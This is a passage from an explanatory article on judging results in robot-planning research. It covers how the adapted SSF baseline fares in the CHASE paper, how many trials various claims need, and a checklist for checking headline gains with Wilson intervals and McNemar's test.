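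Time comparisons can leave out the language model's response time. Liao and colleagues exclude an average of 1.76 seconds per query. That delay is negligible for a controller that takes 40 to 135 seconds, but it would nearly double the time of a planner that takes two seconds.

Averages over successful trials can also mislead. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the language-model planner averaged 3.1 actions per success, compared with 3.6 for SSF. This doesn't show that the planner searched more efficiently, because SSF succeeded in twice as many trials and solved every problem the planner did.

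### The SSF baseline in CHASE

A method's score can fall sharply when another team uses it as a baseline. *CHASE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can learn a missing skill, such as opening a drawer, to finish a task. One of the paper's baselines, "SSF (adapted)", has success rates as low as zero.

It is essentially the same method. The researchers cite Agarwal and colleagues' paper and keep SSF's way of updating its belief and choosing actions, but they connect it to different skills and test it on different robots and tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across simulated scenes.

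| Condition | SSF (adapted) | CHASE |
|---|---|---|
| Target's location unknown, all skills available | 60–80% | 70–90% |
| Location known, a needed skill missing | 0–10% | 60–85% |
| Location unknown and a needed skill missing | 0–10% | 50–80% |
| Weighted total | 30–45% | 62.5–86.25% |

Only the first row is comparable with SSF's original result of 14 out of 16 (88%), though it comes from simulated homes and the original came from an office. The 95% interval for the original result, 64% to 97%, overlaps most of the new range, so the two results are compatible.

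SSF cannot learn skills, so its failures in the next two rows don't measure how well it searches. Wang and colleagues make much the same point. Yet those rows, in which a skill is missing, produce most of CHASE's lead in the total. At the lower ends of the ranges, they account for 27.5 of the 32.5 points. When both systems had every skill they needed, CHASE led by about 10 points.

Each range runs from the worst scene to the best and is not a confidence interval. Each scene had 20 trials per condition. If SSF's true success rate were 70% in all six scenes of the first row, chance would typically put about 26 points between its best and worst scenes, so the observed 20-point range is not evidence that some scenes were harder for SSF than others. The total combines the lowest scores from each condition at one end and the highest at the other, so it is not a pooled success rate.

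CHASE needed 10 to 30 minutes per task in simulation, including time to learn skills, while SSF took 3 to 6 minutes. Whether the higher success rate justifies the wait depends on how often the robot will reuse the new skill.

On real hardware, SSF scored 35% to 70% across three search and inspection tasks, and CHASE scored 55% to 85%. In two of those tasks the robot only had to locate an object, whereas in SSF's original test it had to pick the object up. The times reported for these tests exclude training.

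### Current guidance on robot trials

The consensus in recent advice is that ten or twenty trials are too few for most claims. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty in the success rate at about 30 percentage points either way for a robot that succeeds in five of ten trials. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed for several common claims.

| Claim | Trials needed | Source |
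|---|---|---|
| A success rate, to within about 10 points | 100 | *RoboLab*, Abuelsamen |
| A 20-point gap between two robots in matched trials | 57 pairs | Abuelsamen |
| A gap between 60% and 70% in separate trials | 356 per robot | *Physical AI* |
| A particular change to the scene lowers success | 101 with the change and 101 without | Abuelsamen |

The second and third rows assume that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For robustness tests, Abuelsamen also recommends publishing both success rates with their intervals, and reporting an interval for the ratio of the two rates only after the full number of trials.

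Few hardware studies approach these numbers. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments in Abuelsamen's survey, 19 don't report the number of trials. Among those that do, the most common number is ten per condition. Nobody has yet followed all of Abuelsamen's recommendations. Doing so to compare two robots on three tasks would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours even at a minute each.

Researchers can reduce the number of trials they need by recording partial progress instead of only success or failure. Abuelsamen cites a study that needed 80 trials to establish a difference from success alone, but 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with sequential testing, which lets researchers check the results as they arrive and stop early. The test has to account for those repeated checks. Otherwise, stopping at the first favourable result greatly raises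 the risk of a false positive.

More trials won't make a comparison reliable if conditions change between them. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a case of a robot going from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, with identical starting positions, after an unrelated change to the laboratory. If a team tests the baseline on Monday and the new method on Friday, a change like this could look like a gain or hide one. *Mulligan* therefore alternates between methods within one session and starts each from the same positions.

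Abuelsamen summarises similar advice from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who recommend writing down the success criteria before the test and having someone who did not write them score the runs. The scorer should also not know which method is running. These precautions matter most when success involves judgement, such as whether a mug resting on the edge of the sink is "in" it.

### Checking a headline gain

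These steps will catch most of the problems above:

1. Find the number of successes and trials for the new method, the baseline and the clean condition. If the paper gives only a percentage gain, don't rely on it.
2. Calculate the difference in points and the share of lost performance recovered. Ignore the relative gain if the baseline succeeded only a few times.
3. Check what counted as success. In clutter, look for the collision-free rate.
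4. Check that both systems had the same scenes, information, skills, attempts and time, and that the time includes calls to the language model.
5. Calculate a Wilson interval for each rate. If the trials were matched, count those in which only one system succeeded and apply McNemar's test.
6. Count the comparisons in the paper. If the headline comes from one task, use the result over all tasks instead.
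7. Look for a simpler version of the method, or a simple rule with the same information, that does equally well.
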